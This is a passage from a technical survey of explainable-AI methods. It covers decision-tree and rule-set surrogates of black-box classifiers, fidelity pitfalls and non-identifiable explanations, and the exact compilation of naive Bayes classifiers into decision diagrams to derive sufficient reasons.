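*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an early algorithm for approximating a black box with a decision tree. Craven and Shavlik designed it for neural networks, but it only needs to be able to query the model.

An ordinary tree-learning algorithm has fewer examples for choosing each split as the tree gets deeper, because every split divides the training data. One of Craven and Shavlik's data sets describes 303 heart patients. After three even splits, fewer than 40 of them would reach each node, which is too few to choose the next split reliably. TREPAN adds artificial patients who satisfy all the tests on the path to the node and has the network label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 real and artificial cases before each split.

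TREPAN generates an artificial case by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, which ignores correlations between features. In the admissions example, 29% of real applicants have both W and G, but only 13% of TREPAN's artificial applicants would. TREPAN would therefore choose its splits partly using combinations that are rare among real applicants.

A TREPAN tree can use "m-of-n" tests, which pass if at least *m* of their *n* conditions are true, like the "at least three of the four" rule above. To build one, TREPAN starts with the best test on a single feature. It then adds conditions one at a time, either leaving *m* unchanged or raising it by one, as long as this improves the split.

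TREPAN also changes the order in which the tree grows. Most tree algorithms finish one branch before starting the next, while TREPAN always expands the node with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{reach}(n) \times (1 - \mathrm{fidelity}(n))$$

where $\mathrm{reach}(n)$ is the estimated share of cases that arrive at node $n$, and $\mathrm{fidelity}(n)$ is the share of those cases for which the tree agrees with the network. Every case ends up in exactly one leaf, so these values add up to the tree's total disagreement with the network:

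$$1 - \mathrm{fid} = \sum_{n \in \text{leaves}} \mathrm{reach}(n) \times (1 - \mathrm{fidelity}(n))$$

A node's value is therefore the most that splitting it could add to the tree's overall fidelity. The following invented numbers show how TREPAN chooses which node to split.

| Leaf | Reach | Fidelity | Reach × (1 − fidelity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.024 |
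| C | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.006 |

The tree agrees with the network on 94% of cases. TREPAN expands A first because A contributes more errors in total, even though the tree's error rate is six times as high in B. If the split reduces A's contribution from 0.030 to 0.010, overall fidelity rises to 96%, and TREPAN would expand B next. But if the tree has already reached its size limit, B isn't split, and the tree still disagrees with the network on 30% of the people in B.

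TREPAN stops growing the tree when it reaches its size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments. It also turns a node into a leaf once the network's predictions show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the cases there belong to one class. This takes about 59 predictions if they all agree. Such a leaf can still contain a small group of cases that the network classifies differently.

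Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which learn trees directly from the true labels. C4.5 tests single features, and ID2-of-3 uses m-of-n tests.

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
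| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Replacing the network with the TREPAN tree would lower accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 points, though the fidelity scores alone would allow a much larger drop. TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than trees trained on the true labels, and the difference was statistically significant on every data set except promoters. The m-of-n tests can't explain this, because ID2-of-3 also uses them and is trained on the true labels. The likely reasons are that the network's labels are less noisy than the true ones and that TREPAN can use the network to label as many examples as it needs, but the experiments don't separate these effects.

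TREPAN's trees were small. For protein coding, its tree had 10 internal nodes, while C4.5's had 155. TREPAN's m-of-n tests contained 36 conditions in total, compared with 155 for C4.5. On the other data sets, TREPAN used slightly to substantially more conditions than C4.5, so its trees aren't always easier to read. The networks were tiny by current standards, with at most 40 hidden units.

### Extracting trees from better samples

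Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also label artificial cases at each node, but generate them more realistically by drawing them from a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the training data. Features are independent within each component, but the mixture as a whole can represent correlations. The admissions data have exactly this structure, with one component for each class, so a similar mixture for yes/no features could generate applicants with both W and G at the correct rate of 29%.

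To find the best split at a node, the algorithm samples directly from the part of the mixture that satisfies all the tests on the path to that node. An older method, born-again trees, generates cases from the whole distribution and discards those that fail the tests, so it obtains few new cases deep in the tree.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the extracted tree approaches the one that their greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. This guarantee covers only sampling error, so the tree can still be a poor copy if the black box is too complicated for a tree of the chosen size.

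Their trees had higher fidelity than those from CART, a standard tree algorithm, in all 12 tests. The table shows some of the results as F1 scores.

| Black box | Its score on the true labels | Fidelity of extracted tree | Fidelity of CART tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, random forest | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Dermatology, neural network | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer, random forest | 0.749 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
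| Prostate cancer, neural network | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

Many of the improvements are small, and so are the data sets. The prostate data cover 97 patients.

The main case study was a random forest that predicts the risk of diabetes from 384 features. The forest was weak, with an F1 score of only 0.24 on the true labels, and the extracted tree revealed a serious flaw. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest predicted a lower risk for those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently and might have received advice that reduced their risk. Anyone who used the forest to allocate preventive care might therefore withdraw that care from people who still needed it.

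A ranking of features would not have revealed this. None of the diagnoses in that part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most influential features, because the effect exists only in one group. A diagnosis of abdominal pain had a correlation of 0.008 with high risk across all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol.

In one study, 46 graduate students answered questions about the tree at least as accurately as questions about a rule list, although the tree was much larger. On a question about which parts of the model applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list, where each rule applies only if all earlier ones fail. Bastani and colleagues then checked the correct answers against the forest itself and found that all four from the tree were true of it, as were three of the four from the rule list.

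### Rule sets with a size limit

Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, avoid the problem with rule lists by using rules whose order doesn't matter. Their method, BETA, arranges the rules in two levels. An outer condition defines a group, such as patients over 50, and the inner rules describe how the black box classifies people in that group.

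The user sets a maximum for the number of rules, the number of groups and the length of any condition. Within those limits, BETA looks for short rules that cover many cases, rarely overlap and rarely disagree with the black box. It combines these goals into a weighted score. Finding the best set of rules is impractical, so BETA uses a search that is guaranteed to reach at least about one fifth of the best possible score.

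That guarantee is weaker than it looks because BETA keeps the score positive by subtracting each penalty from a large constant, and these constants count towards the total. With equal weights, even an empty set of rules achieves at least half of the best possible score, so the evidence for BETA's fidelity has to come from experiments.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested BETA on a neural network that diagnoses depression, using records of about 33,000 people. BETA agreed with the network on about 85% of cases with an average of 10 conditions per rule. Other rule-based methods needed at least 20, though even 10 are hard to keep in mind. BETA reached the same level of agreement with five groups, while LIME needed about 20 local models.

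They also asked 33 people questions about the network's behaviour, giving each person one type of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| BETA | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Unordered rules in one level | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Rule list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

Another 11 people saw BETA rules built around the features in each question. They answered 98.3% of the questions correctly, in an average of 78 seconds. The questions tested whether people understood the rules, so a "correct" answer could still be wrong about the network where the rules and the network disagree. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea of user-chosen groups into a method called MUSE.

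### Merging local rules into global ones

*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) builds a global surrogate from local ones. It starts with one LORE rule for each of many instances, then repeatedly merges the sets of rules that cover the most similar cases.

If two rules lead to the same decision, GLocalX can merge them into a more general rule. For example, "deny office clerks aged 50 or over" and "deny anyone aged 40 or over" become "deny anyone aged 40 or over". If two rules conflict, it keeps the one with higher fidelity and narrows the other. It accepts a merge only if this improves the balance of fidelity and simplicity, and at the end it discards the least faithful rules.

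Narrowing the weaker of two overlapping rules can remove cases outside the overlap. In one of Setzu and colleagues' examples, the stronger rule covers people aged at least 25 who ask for at least 10,000, and the weaker rule covers people aged at least 20 who ask for more than 8,000. After narrowing, the weaker rule covers only ages 20 to 25 and amounts from 8,000 to 10,000. Neither rule now covers a 30-year-old who asks for 9,000, whom only the weaker rule covered before.

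The table compares GLocalX's fidelity with that of two decision trees and the unmerged local rules. The number of rules is in brackets. The Adult data set covers income, COMPAS covers rearrest, and the tax data come from the Italian Ministry of Economics.

| Black box | GLocalX | Tree of depth 4 | Full tree | Unmerged local rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, neural network | 0.912 (5) | 0.908 (28) | 0.917 (1,068) | 0.880 |
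| Adult, random forest | 0.902 (10) | 0.935 (26) | 0.959 (926) | 0.876 |
| Adult, support vector machine | 0.865 (10) | 0.854 (24) | 0.875 (2,956) | 0.854 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.759 (3) | 0.780 (30) | 0.789 (1,014) | 0.627 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) | 0.906 (452) | 0.658 |
| COMPAS, support vector machine | 0.860 (6) | 0.850 (30) | 0.875 (824) | 0.696 |
| Tax fraud, random forest | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 (28) | 0.853 (976) | 0.794 |
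| German credit, random forest | 0.786 (2) | 0.796 (28) | 0.830 (76) | 0.766 |

Merging clearly helps, especially on COMPAS, where more than 1,500 overlapping local rules make a poor global model. GLocalX does better than the small tree in four comparisons and worse in four, usually with far fewer rules. The full trees are more faithful than GLocalX in seven of the eight, but a tree with 1,000 rules is too large for a person to read.

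Some of these scores may be less impressive than they seem. For the support vector machine on Adult, the small tree and the unmerged rules both score 0.854. That would happen if the black box predicted the same class for 85.4% of people and both surrogates predicted that class for everyone. GLocalX's 0.865 would then be barely better than always predicting that class.

The rule count can also mislead. Setzu and colleagues print the six rules for the random forest on COMPAS, and three of them are special cases of other rules with the same outcome. The most accurate applicable rule decides the prediction, so these three matter only for settling conflicts. The printed outcomes also look wrong. One rule predicts that men under 45 with at least four earlier offences will not reoffend. But in the accompanying statistics, people predicted to reoffend have 9.9 earlier offences on average, and the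 others have 2.8. The two labels are probably swapped, which would be much harder to notice in a less readable model.

Setzu and colleagues suggest that GLocalX could replace the black box, with an average accuracy of 0.726 on COMPAS and 0.792 on Adult. Their accuracy figures are inconsistent, though, so the fidelity results are better evidence. On COMPAS, the black boxes have an average accuracy of 0.673, and the small trees have an average fidelity of 0.839. A tree can be right where its black box is wrong only if the two disagree, so the trees' average accuracy can be at most 0.834, but the reported figure is 0.868.

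### Comparing the surrogate with a model of real outcomes

A surrogate can show that a lender's model gives higher risk scores to people with a certain job, but not whether those people default more often. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) train two readable models to check this. One learns to reproduce the black box's risk scores, and the other learns from the true outcomes. If a feature raises the risk in the first model but not in the second, the black box may be treating it in a way the data don't justify.

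This approach needs only a data set with recorded scores and outcomes, so an auditor who cannot query the black box can still use it. Tan and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, police stops, a Chicago police risk score and loans from Lending Club. They also developed a statistical test for whether the data lack an important feature that the black box uses. According to this test, the data that ProPublica used to study COMPAS probably lack such a feature.

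The admissions classifier shows why a missing feature is a problem. Suppose an auditor has no data on work experience. The best surrogate that uses only the other three features is "admit if G", which has a fidelity of 92.0%. Despite this fairly high fidelity, the surrogate leaves out work experience, which matters as much to the decision as grades do.

### Errors in small groups

Average fidelity can hide large errors in a small group. If a group makes up a share $s$ of all cases, its own fidelity could be as low as

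$$1 - \frac{1 - \mathrm{fid}}{s}$$

or zero if this number is negative. With an overall fidelity of 96%, a surrogate could be wrong about half of a group that makes up 8% of cases, and about everyone in a group that makes up 4%.

Methods that maximise average fidelity under a size limit make this outcome more likely, because correcting errors in a small group improves the average only slightly. This is why TREPAN's formula leaves group B for later in the invented example above.

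A simple precaution is to print each leaf or rule with its fidelity and the number of held-out cases used to calculate it. This would have exposed group B, but it won't expose a group that the surrogate doesn't separate from the rest. For example, if a tree never splits on age, its errors for older people may be spread over many leaves, so one also has to calculate fidelity directly for any group of particular concern.

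### Surrogates that swap correlated features

Even high fidelity in every group doesn't show that the surrogate uses the same features as the black box, which was Rudin's complaint about ProPublica's model of COMPAS. The surrogates "admit if W" and "admit if G" use different features, but each agrees with the admissions classifier on about 92% of applicants, because most applicants have both W and G or neither.

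*How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still use entirely different features from the black box, if the two sets are strongly correlated. The paper adapts MUSE to produce explanations that favor features users consider relevant and leave out ones they consider problematic, such as race and gender. Users' trust in the model depended strongly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. A company could therefore use a very faithful surrogate to mislead users into trusting a discriminatory model.

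Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tree used the cart's position, although the correct action shouldn't depend on it. In the training simulation, the cart always started from a similar place, so its position was closely related to its speed, and the controller could use either. Queries to the controller confirmed the tree's answers. The controller may therefore fail if the cart starts somewhere else.

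Querying the black box on inputs where the correlated features differ can reveal a swap. Among the 15% of applicants with exactly one of W and G, "admit if W" agrees with the classifier 53% of the time and "admit if G" 47% of the time, so neither does much better than chance. TREPAN ignores correlations when it generates artificial applicants, which is useful here because 46% of them would have exactly one of the two features.

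### When several surrogates fit equally well

Sometimes no single surrogate is best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem affects most explanations of AI systems. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Similarly, many interpretability methods find plausible explanations in neural networks with random weights.

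*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation as a surrogate that has to answer a set of questions about the model. Three choices define the task:

- $\mu$, the distribution of questions;
- $\mathcal{E}$, the set of explanations to choose from;
- $D$, the measure of error.

The best explanation minimises the average error

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big]$$

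where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the model's true answer to question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer according to explanation $e$. For a global surrogate, each question could be "what does the black box predict for this input?", and the average error would be one minus the fidelity. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error. If several do, more data of the same kind can't decide between them.

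The admissions classifier has this problem even when the surrogate tree matches it on every applicant. W and G play identical roles in its final decisions, so swapping them in a matching tree gives another matching tree. The 24 smallest matching trees each have seven tests, and half start with W and half with G. A reader who sees only one of them might conclude that the feature at the top matters most. Preferring small trees doesn't help, because all 24 are the same size.

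These trees describe the same function, so no query to the classifier can tell them apart. Queries can distinguish the rules "admit if W" and "admit if G", which are different functions, but a small sample may still lead to the wrong choice. "Admit if W" has the higher fidelity by 0.8 points, but with 1,000 held-out applicants, "admit if G" would score higher about a quarter of the time.

Extracted trees vary in practice too, though better sampling makes them more consistent. Bastani and colleagues extracted 10 trees from the same forest trained on diabetes data and compared the tests at corresponding nodes. In an average pair of trees, 52% of the tests were identical with 2,000 samples per split, and 67% with 20,000. For born-again trees, the figures were only 22% and 25%.

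*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends asking more informative questions. In its smallest example, a model copies its input to two internal components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation that contains only A or only B predicts every output correctly. But if we force A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1 and the explanation with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A in the same way, which leaves the one that contains both. Similarly, changing an applicant's work experience without changing the grades distinguishes between global surrogates that otherwise fit equally well.

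If several explanations remain, the recommendation is to report them all, or at least show how much the result varies. For a tree, one could repeat the extraction on resampled data and give the share of trees that contain each test.

The other main proposal is to compare the result with what the same method finds in models that haven't learned the task. One creates $B$ such models, for example by randomising the weights or shuffling the training labels, and applies the method to each. If $k$ of them score at least as well as the real model, the p-value is

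$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 20 such models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. In one experiment, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the internal activations of BERT, a language model, much better than random guessing at every layer. But no layer's results were significantly better than those from 100 randomised copies of BERT.

For a global surrogate, this test is relevant when someone claims that a pattern in the tree, such as a link between a diagnosis and diabetes, reflects something the black box has learned. If models trained on shuffled labels often produce patterns of the same strength, there is little reason to believe the claim. High fidelity is not enough to support it, because a tree can also imitate a useless model trained on shuffled labels very faithfully.

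### A surrogate that changes as new predictions arrive

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a surrogate up to date for as long as the black box is in use, whereas the usual practice is to fit it once and leave it unchanged. The idea comes from constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science in which a good theory has to fit everything observed so far but doesn't have to be a true account of what lies behind it. The surrogate must therefore agree with every recorded prediction of the black box, and a single contradiction triggers an update. The proposal also calls for a record of all observations and updates, so that an auditor can trace each rule back to the cases behind it.

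Perfect agreement with past predictions still leaves many possible surrogates. Müller and colleagues reduce their number by recording LIME's feature weights along with each prediction. Their algorithm, CoBoT, takes up to three features with the largest positive weights and places the case in a "box", a range of values for those features with a single predicted class. It makes a change in three situations:

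- If LIME picks a new combination of features, CoBoT creates a box for it.
- If the case falls outside the existing boxes for its features, CoBoT stretches a box of the right class to include it, or creates a new one if stretching would cause a contradiction.
- If the case falls in a box of the wrong class, CoBoT breaks up that box and redistributes its cases.

If two cases have identical values for the chosen features but different predictions, CoBoT allows one more feature per rule and rebuilds everything.

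Müller and colleagues tested this on a neural network that sorts abalones, a type of shellfish, into three classes with an accuracy of 0.64. After 4,177 predictions, the surrogate consisted of 20 boxes covering 16 combinations of features. Only 187 of those predictions, or 4.5%, required an update.

The 95.5% of predictions that required no update do not measure fidelity in the usual sense. CoBoT gets the network's prediction first, then uses LIME's explanation of that prediction to decide which boxes to check. With 20 boxes for 16 combinations, at least 12 combinations have only one box. Within each of those 12 or more, every recorded case has the same class, so LIME's choice of features alone reveals the class. To apply the rules to a new abalone, a user would have to query the network first, and another run of LIME might select different features and lead to a different box.

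## Compiling a Bayesian network classifier into an exact logical form

A surrogate that agrees with every prediction recorded so far can still be wrong about the next one. Users of a Bayesian network classifier with discrete features can avoid this risk by using an exact representation of its decision function, which maps feature values to yes or no. Chan and Darwiche found a way to build this representation without listing every combination of feature values, and Shih and colleagues then used it to explain individual decisions.

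The stored map makes the same decision as the classifier for every possible input, so its fidelity is 100% and its predictive accuracy is the same as the classifier's. The main drawback is that building the map can take hours or exhaust a computer's memory. The map also leaves out the probabilities, so it doesn't show whether an applicant was borderline or near-certain.

Compilation, the process of building the map, needs the network's graph and probability tables, so it is not model-agnostic. With four yes/no features, the map could be built just by querying the model on all 16 combinations, but 30 features have about a billion. The algorithms that produce explanations need only the finished map, and they work on any function in the same form, whatever kind of model it came from.

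### Building the diagram

Chan and Darwiche store the map as an ordered decision diagram. Like a decision tree, the diagram starts with a test on one feature and ends in a decision. Every path tests the features in the same order. Several paths can lead to the same node, which keeps the diagram small.

Shih and colleagues describe a simple version of the algorithm, called expand-then-merge. For each feature in turn, it expands the diagram by adding a test on that feature at every open end. It then merges any open ends that would lead to the same decision as each other for every combination of values of the remaining features.

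The diagram for the university admissions classifier tests work experience (W), expected grades (G), first-time status (F) and entrance exam (E), in that order. After W and G, it has four open branches, each with its own probability of "admit".

| W | G | Probability of "admit" so far | Log-odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.973 | 3.591 |
| yes | no | 0.122 | −1.976 |
| no | yes | 0.144 | −1.784 |
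| no | no | 0.0006 | −7.351 |

The values of F and E are not yet set. In a naive Bayes classifier, each of their values adds a fixed weight to the log-odds, regardless of W and G. Together they add 2.234 if both are positive, 0.905 if only F is, 0 if only E is, and −1.329 if neither is. The classifier admits an applicant if the final log-odds are at least 0, so the log-odds so far determine how the decision depends on F and E.

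| Log-odds so far | Equivalent probability | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.329 or more | 0.791 or more | everyone |
| 0 to 1.329 | 0.500 to 0.791 | applicants with F or E |
| −0.905 to 0 | 0.288 to 0.500 | applicants with F |
| −2.234 to −0.905 | 0.097 to 0.288 | applicants with both F and E |
| below −2.234 | below 0.097 | nobody |

An applicant with work experience but without the grades has a probability of 0.122, and one with the grades but without work experience has 0.144. Both probabilities fall in the fourth row, so both applicants need F and E to get in. The algorithm merges the two open ends, although their probabilities differ. It needs no further tests when W and G are both positive or both negative, because the decision is already certain.

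The finished diagram has five decision nodes. Two of them test G, one for applicants with work experience and one for those without.

| Node | If yes, go to | If no, go to |
|---|---|---|
| W (start) | G, first node | G, second node |
| G, first node | admit | F |
| G, second node | F | reject |
| F | E | reject |
| E | admit | reject |

Three kinds of applicant reach "admit": those with W and G, those with W, F and E, and those with F, E and G. As a formula, where ∨ means "or", the classifier admits an applicant exactly when

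$$WG \lor WFE \lor FEG$$

is true. The smallest decision tree that makes the same decisions needs seven tests, because it has to repeat the tests on F and E.

Chan and Darwiche's algorithm finds these merges without working out the whole table. It follows one path to the end and then works backwards, storing with each node the range of log-odds for which that node is correct, called the equivalence interval. In the example, the E node is correct for log-odds from −0.981 to 0.348. Being a first-time applicant adds 1.253, so the F node above it is correct from −2.234 to −0.905. When the algorithm later reaches the applicants with grades but no work experience, their log-odds of −1.784 fall in the F node's interval, so it reuses that node instead of examining F and E again.

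The order of the features affects the size of the diagram. With the order W, F, E, G, the same classifier needs six nodes instead of five.

### How large the diagrams get

If there are $n$ features with at most $b$ values each, the layer of the diagram after $k$ features has at most $b^k$ nodes, because there are only that many ways to set $k$ features. It also has at most $b^{n-k}+1$ nodes, because the remaining features have at most $b^{n-k}$ possible total weights, and these divide the log-odds scale into at most $b^{n-k}+1$ intervals. In the example, the four possible totals for F and E gave five intervals.

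The limit of $b^k$ grows with each layer while the other limit shrinks, so the diagram is widest near the middle. Summing over the layers bounds the number of nodes by $O(b^{n/2})$, and Chan and Darwiche's algorithm takes $O(nb^{n/2})$ time. For 30 yes/no features, the diagram has at most 98,317 nodes. The growth is still exponential, but the exponent is $n/2$ instead of the $n$ for a full list of combinations. A computer that could list every combination of 25 features could therefore build diagrams for about 50 features.

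For random classifiers with 30 yes/no features, the diagrams averaged about 66,000 nodes with a random feature order. Sorting the features by how strongly they affect the log-odds reduced the average to about 50,000. Classifiers trained on real data often needed far fewer nodes than the bound allows. The table shows the smallest diagram that Chan and Darwiche found for each classifier after trying about 100 feature orders.

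| Data set | Features | Possible instances | Upper bound on nodes | Smallest diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 19,683 | 247 | 58 |
| Congressional votes | 16 | 65,536 | 774 | 396 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 20 billion | 46,794 | 9,644 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | 100 billion | 917,488 | 59,905 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 100 trillion | 100 million | 43,638 |

The mushroom diagram is small partly because many of the probabilities in that classifier are 0 or 1, which settles many decisions early. The worst order gave a diagram at most about twice as large as the best. Building a diagram with 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds in 2003.

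Shih and colleagues proved that compiling a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard, so any algorithm is unlikely to be fast for every such classifier. Their proof uses number partitioning, the task of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. No known algorithm does this efficiently for all lists.

A list of numbers can be turned into a classifier with one yes/no feature for each number $a_i$, which adds $a_i$ to the log-odds if it is true and subtracts $a_i$ if it is false. With a prior of 50%, the log-odds of an instance are the sum of the numbers whose features are true minus the sum of the rest, so they are zero exactly when the two groups have equal sums. Flipping every feature reverses the sign of the log-odds, so as many instances have positive log-odds as negative. Exactly half of the instances are therefore positive if the list has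 no balanced split, and fewer than half if it has one, because some instances then have log-odds of zero.

For the list 1, 2, 4, four of the eight instances are positive, which shows that the list has no balanced split. For 1, 2, 3, only three instances are positive, because the list splits evenly as 1 + 2 = 3. Counting the positive instances of a decision diagram takes time proportional to its size, so a fast compiler would solve number partitioning quickly.

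The result concerns the worst case. If all 30 features had the same pair of weights, for example, only the number of positive features would matter, and the diagram would need at most 465 decision nodes.

### Questions about the whole classifier

Analysts can use a finished diagram to answer questions that would otherwise require checking every instance. Chan and Darwiche show how to test whether two classifiers always agree, provided that their diagrams use the same feature order. A hospital could use this to find out whether rounding the probabilities in its network would change any diagnosis, or whether an additional medical test could ever affect the result.

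The equivalence interval of the starting node is the range over which the prior can vary without changing any decision. In the pregnancy network, the prior probability of pregnancy is 87%, but any value from 68.4% to 97.0% gives the same decisions. In the admissions example, the prior is 30%, and the interval runs from 24.9% to 50.8%. The interval is useful when experts can only roughly estimate the prior.

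Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, adds a measure of robustness, the smallest number of features that must change to reverse a decision. Computing it takes one pass through the diagram. For the applicant with all four features, reaching "reject" from either the E node or the F node takes one change. At the first G node, losing the grades is one change and leads to the F node, so reaching "reject" that way takes two. Losing work experience first also takes at least two changes, so this applicant's admission has a robustness of 2.

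Another question is whether a classifier is monotone, meaning that turning a feature from negative to positive never turns a yes into a no. The admissions classifier is monotone, which is desirable because a student should not lose a place by passing an exam. For a diagram with yes/no features, checking monotonicity takes time quadratic in the size of the diagram.

*A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski, 2024) converts the diagram into a logical formula and uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To check a rule, the solver searches for a counterexample. For "admit everyone with W and G", it would find none, which proves the rule for every possible applicant. For "admit everyone with W and F", it would return the applicant who lacks both E and G.

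Stepka and colleagues also check whether a decision changes more than once as a feature rises. A lender might use this to confirm that its model doesn't switch back and forth between approval and rejection as credit scores increase. But the check accepts a single change in either direction, so the lender has to check separately that the model doesn't approve low scores and reject high ones.

### Explaining a yes or a no

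Shih and colleagues define two kinds of explanation for a single decision. One is the minimum-cardinality explanation. For a yes decision, it is a smallest set of the instance's positive features that still produces a yes when every other feature is negative. For a no decision, the roles of positive and negative are reversed.

To explain the decision for the applicant with all four features, one can work backwards through the diagram, counting the fewest positive features needed to reach "admit" from each node. The E node needs one and the F node needs two. The first G node needs only one, because having the grades leads directly to "admit", while the second G node needs three. From the start, the minimum is therefore two, W and G. The explanation is that work experience and grades were enough for admission, even without the other two features.

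The rejection of an applicant who has only the grades has two minimum-cardinality explanations. One keeps the lack of W and F, so the classifier would still reject this applicant if they had passed the exam. The other keeps the lack of W and E, so being a first-time applicant would not have changed the decision either.

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of the instance's feature values that fixes the decision, whatever the other features are. Formally, a set of values $\mathbf{z}$ is a sufficient reason for the decision $f(\mathbf{x})$ if

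$$\mathbf{z} \subseteq \mathbf{x} \quad \text{and} \quad f(\mathbf{x}^*) = f(\mathbf{x}) \ \text{ for every instance } \mathbf{x}^* \supseteq \mathbf{z}$$

and no smaller part of $\mathbf{z}$ has this property. Shih and colleagues call it a PI-explanation, after the prime implicants of logic, and other researchers call it an abductive explanation.

The algorithm for finding sufficient reasons takes one feature at a time. It first looks for reasons that work without the feature and then for those that need it. For the applicant with all four features, it starts with W:

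- With W, the classifier admits anyone who has G, or both F and E.
- Without W, it admits only those who have F, E and G.
- A reason that leaves out W has to work in both cases, which gives FEG.
- The reasons that need W are WG and WFE.

The three sufficient reasons are therefore WG, WFE and FEG. None of them can be shortened. If we drop E from WFE, for instance, an applicant with W and F could lack both E and G, and the classifier would reject that applicant.

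For a monotone classifier, the minimum-cardinality explanations coincide with the shortest sufficient reasons. Here both give W and G. The longer reasons, WFE and FEG, have no minimum-cardinality counterpart, but they show that this applicant would keep the place without the grades or without the work experience.

An anchor is similar to a sufficient reason but only has to hold with high probability. Work experience alone was an anchor at a target precision of 80%, but it is not a sufficient reason because some applicants with work experience don't get in.

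### Explaining a vote record

Shih and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on a naive Bayes classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 key votes. The classifier was right 91.0% of the time, and its diagram had 630 nodes.

The classifier correctly labelled one Republican who had voted yes on seven issues. Each minimum-cardinality explanation contained only three of those votes, for example the ones on freezing physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime. The member could have reversed the other four yes votes and the classifier would still have predicted "Republican".

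The sufficient reasons were much longer. This one decision had 30 of them, and the two shortest each contained nine votes. One of those two consisted of four yes votes and five no votes. The three yes votes in the short explanation are therefore not enough by themselves. They are enough only if the member's no votes stay as they are, which a reader could easily miss.

This difference comes from how the data represent a vote. For some issues, a yes vote makes "Republican" less likely, so the classifier isn't monotone. In a naive Bayes classifier, a yes vote on a given issue always pushes the prediction in the same direction, so recoding each vote as "on the Republican side" or "on the Democratic side" would make the classifier monotone. The minimum-cardinality explanations for this member would then also contain nine votes. Sufficient reasons are therefore the safer choice for classifiers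 that aren't monotone.

Across all of the classifier's decisions, there were 506 different sufficient reasons.

| Number of votes in the reason | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reasons | 35 | 308 | 143 | 19 | 1 |

No decision has a sufficient reason with fewer than nine votes. A nine-vote reason leaves seven votes free, so it covers 128 of the 65,536 possible records, or 0.2%. These explanations are long and narrow because they must hold for every possible record, including ones that no politician would ever produce. The definition also gives a user who has to choose one of 30 reasons no guidance beyond favoring shorter ones.

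### Finding a reason without a diagram

Finding a sufficient reason for a naive Bayes decision doesn't require compiling the classifier. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) shows that sorting a list of numbers is enough.

The applicant with all four features has log-odds of 5.825. Losing G lowers them by 5.567, losing W by 5.375, losing F by 2.234 and losing E by 1.329. If all four could change, the log-odds could fall by 14.505, to −8.680. To guarantee admission, we have to hold enough features fixed to prevent at least 8.680 of that fall. The two features with the largest effects, G and W, together prevent 10.942, so WG is a shortest sufficient reason. WFE prevents 8.938 and FEG prevents 9.130, so these are also sufficient, while W and F alone prevent only 7.609.

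The sorting takes time proportional to $n \log n$, and finding further reasons takes little extra work. In tests on 37 data sets, Marques-Silva and colleagues took at most 12 seconds to list a million reasons for one instance. They stopped counting at a million reasons per instance, and the average was still more than 29,000.

They also tried to compile classifiers for the same data sets, but the compiler finished only nine of the 37 within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. This comparison makes compilation look worse than it has to be, because the software accepted only yes/no features and a feature with ten values became ten separate features. One ten-valued feature multiplies the size bound of $b^{n/2}$ by about 3, but ten yes/no features multiply it by 32. Chan and Darwiche's original algorithm handles features with many values directly.

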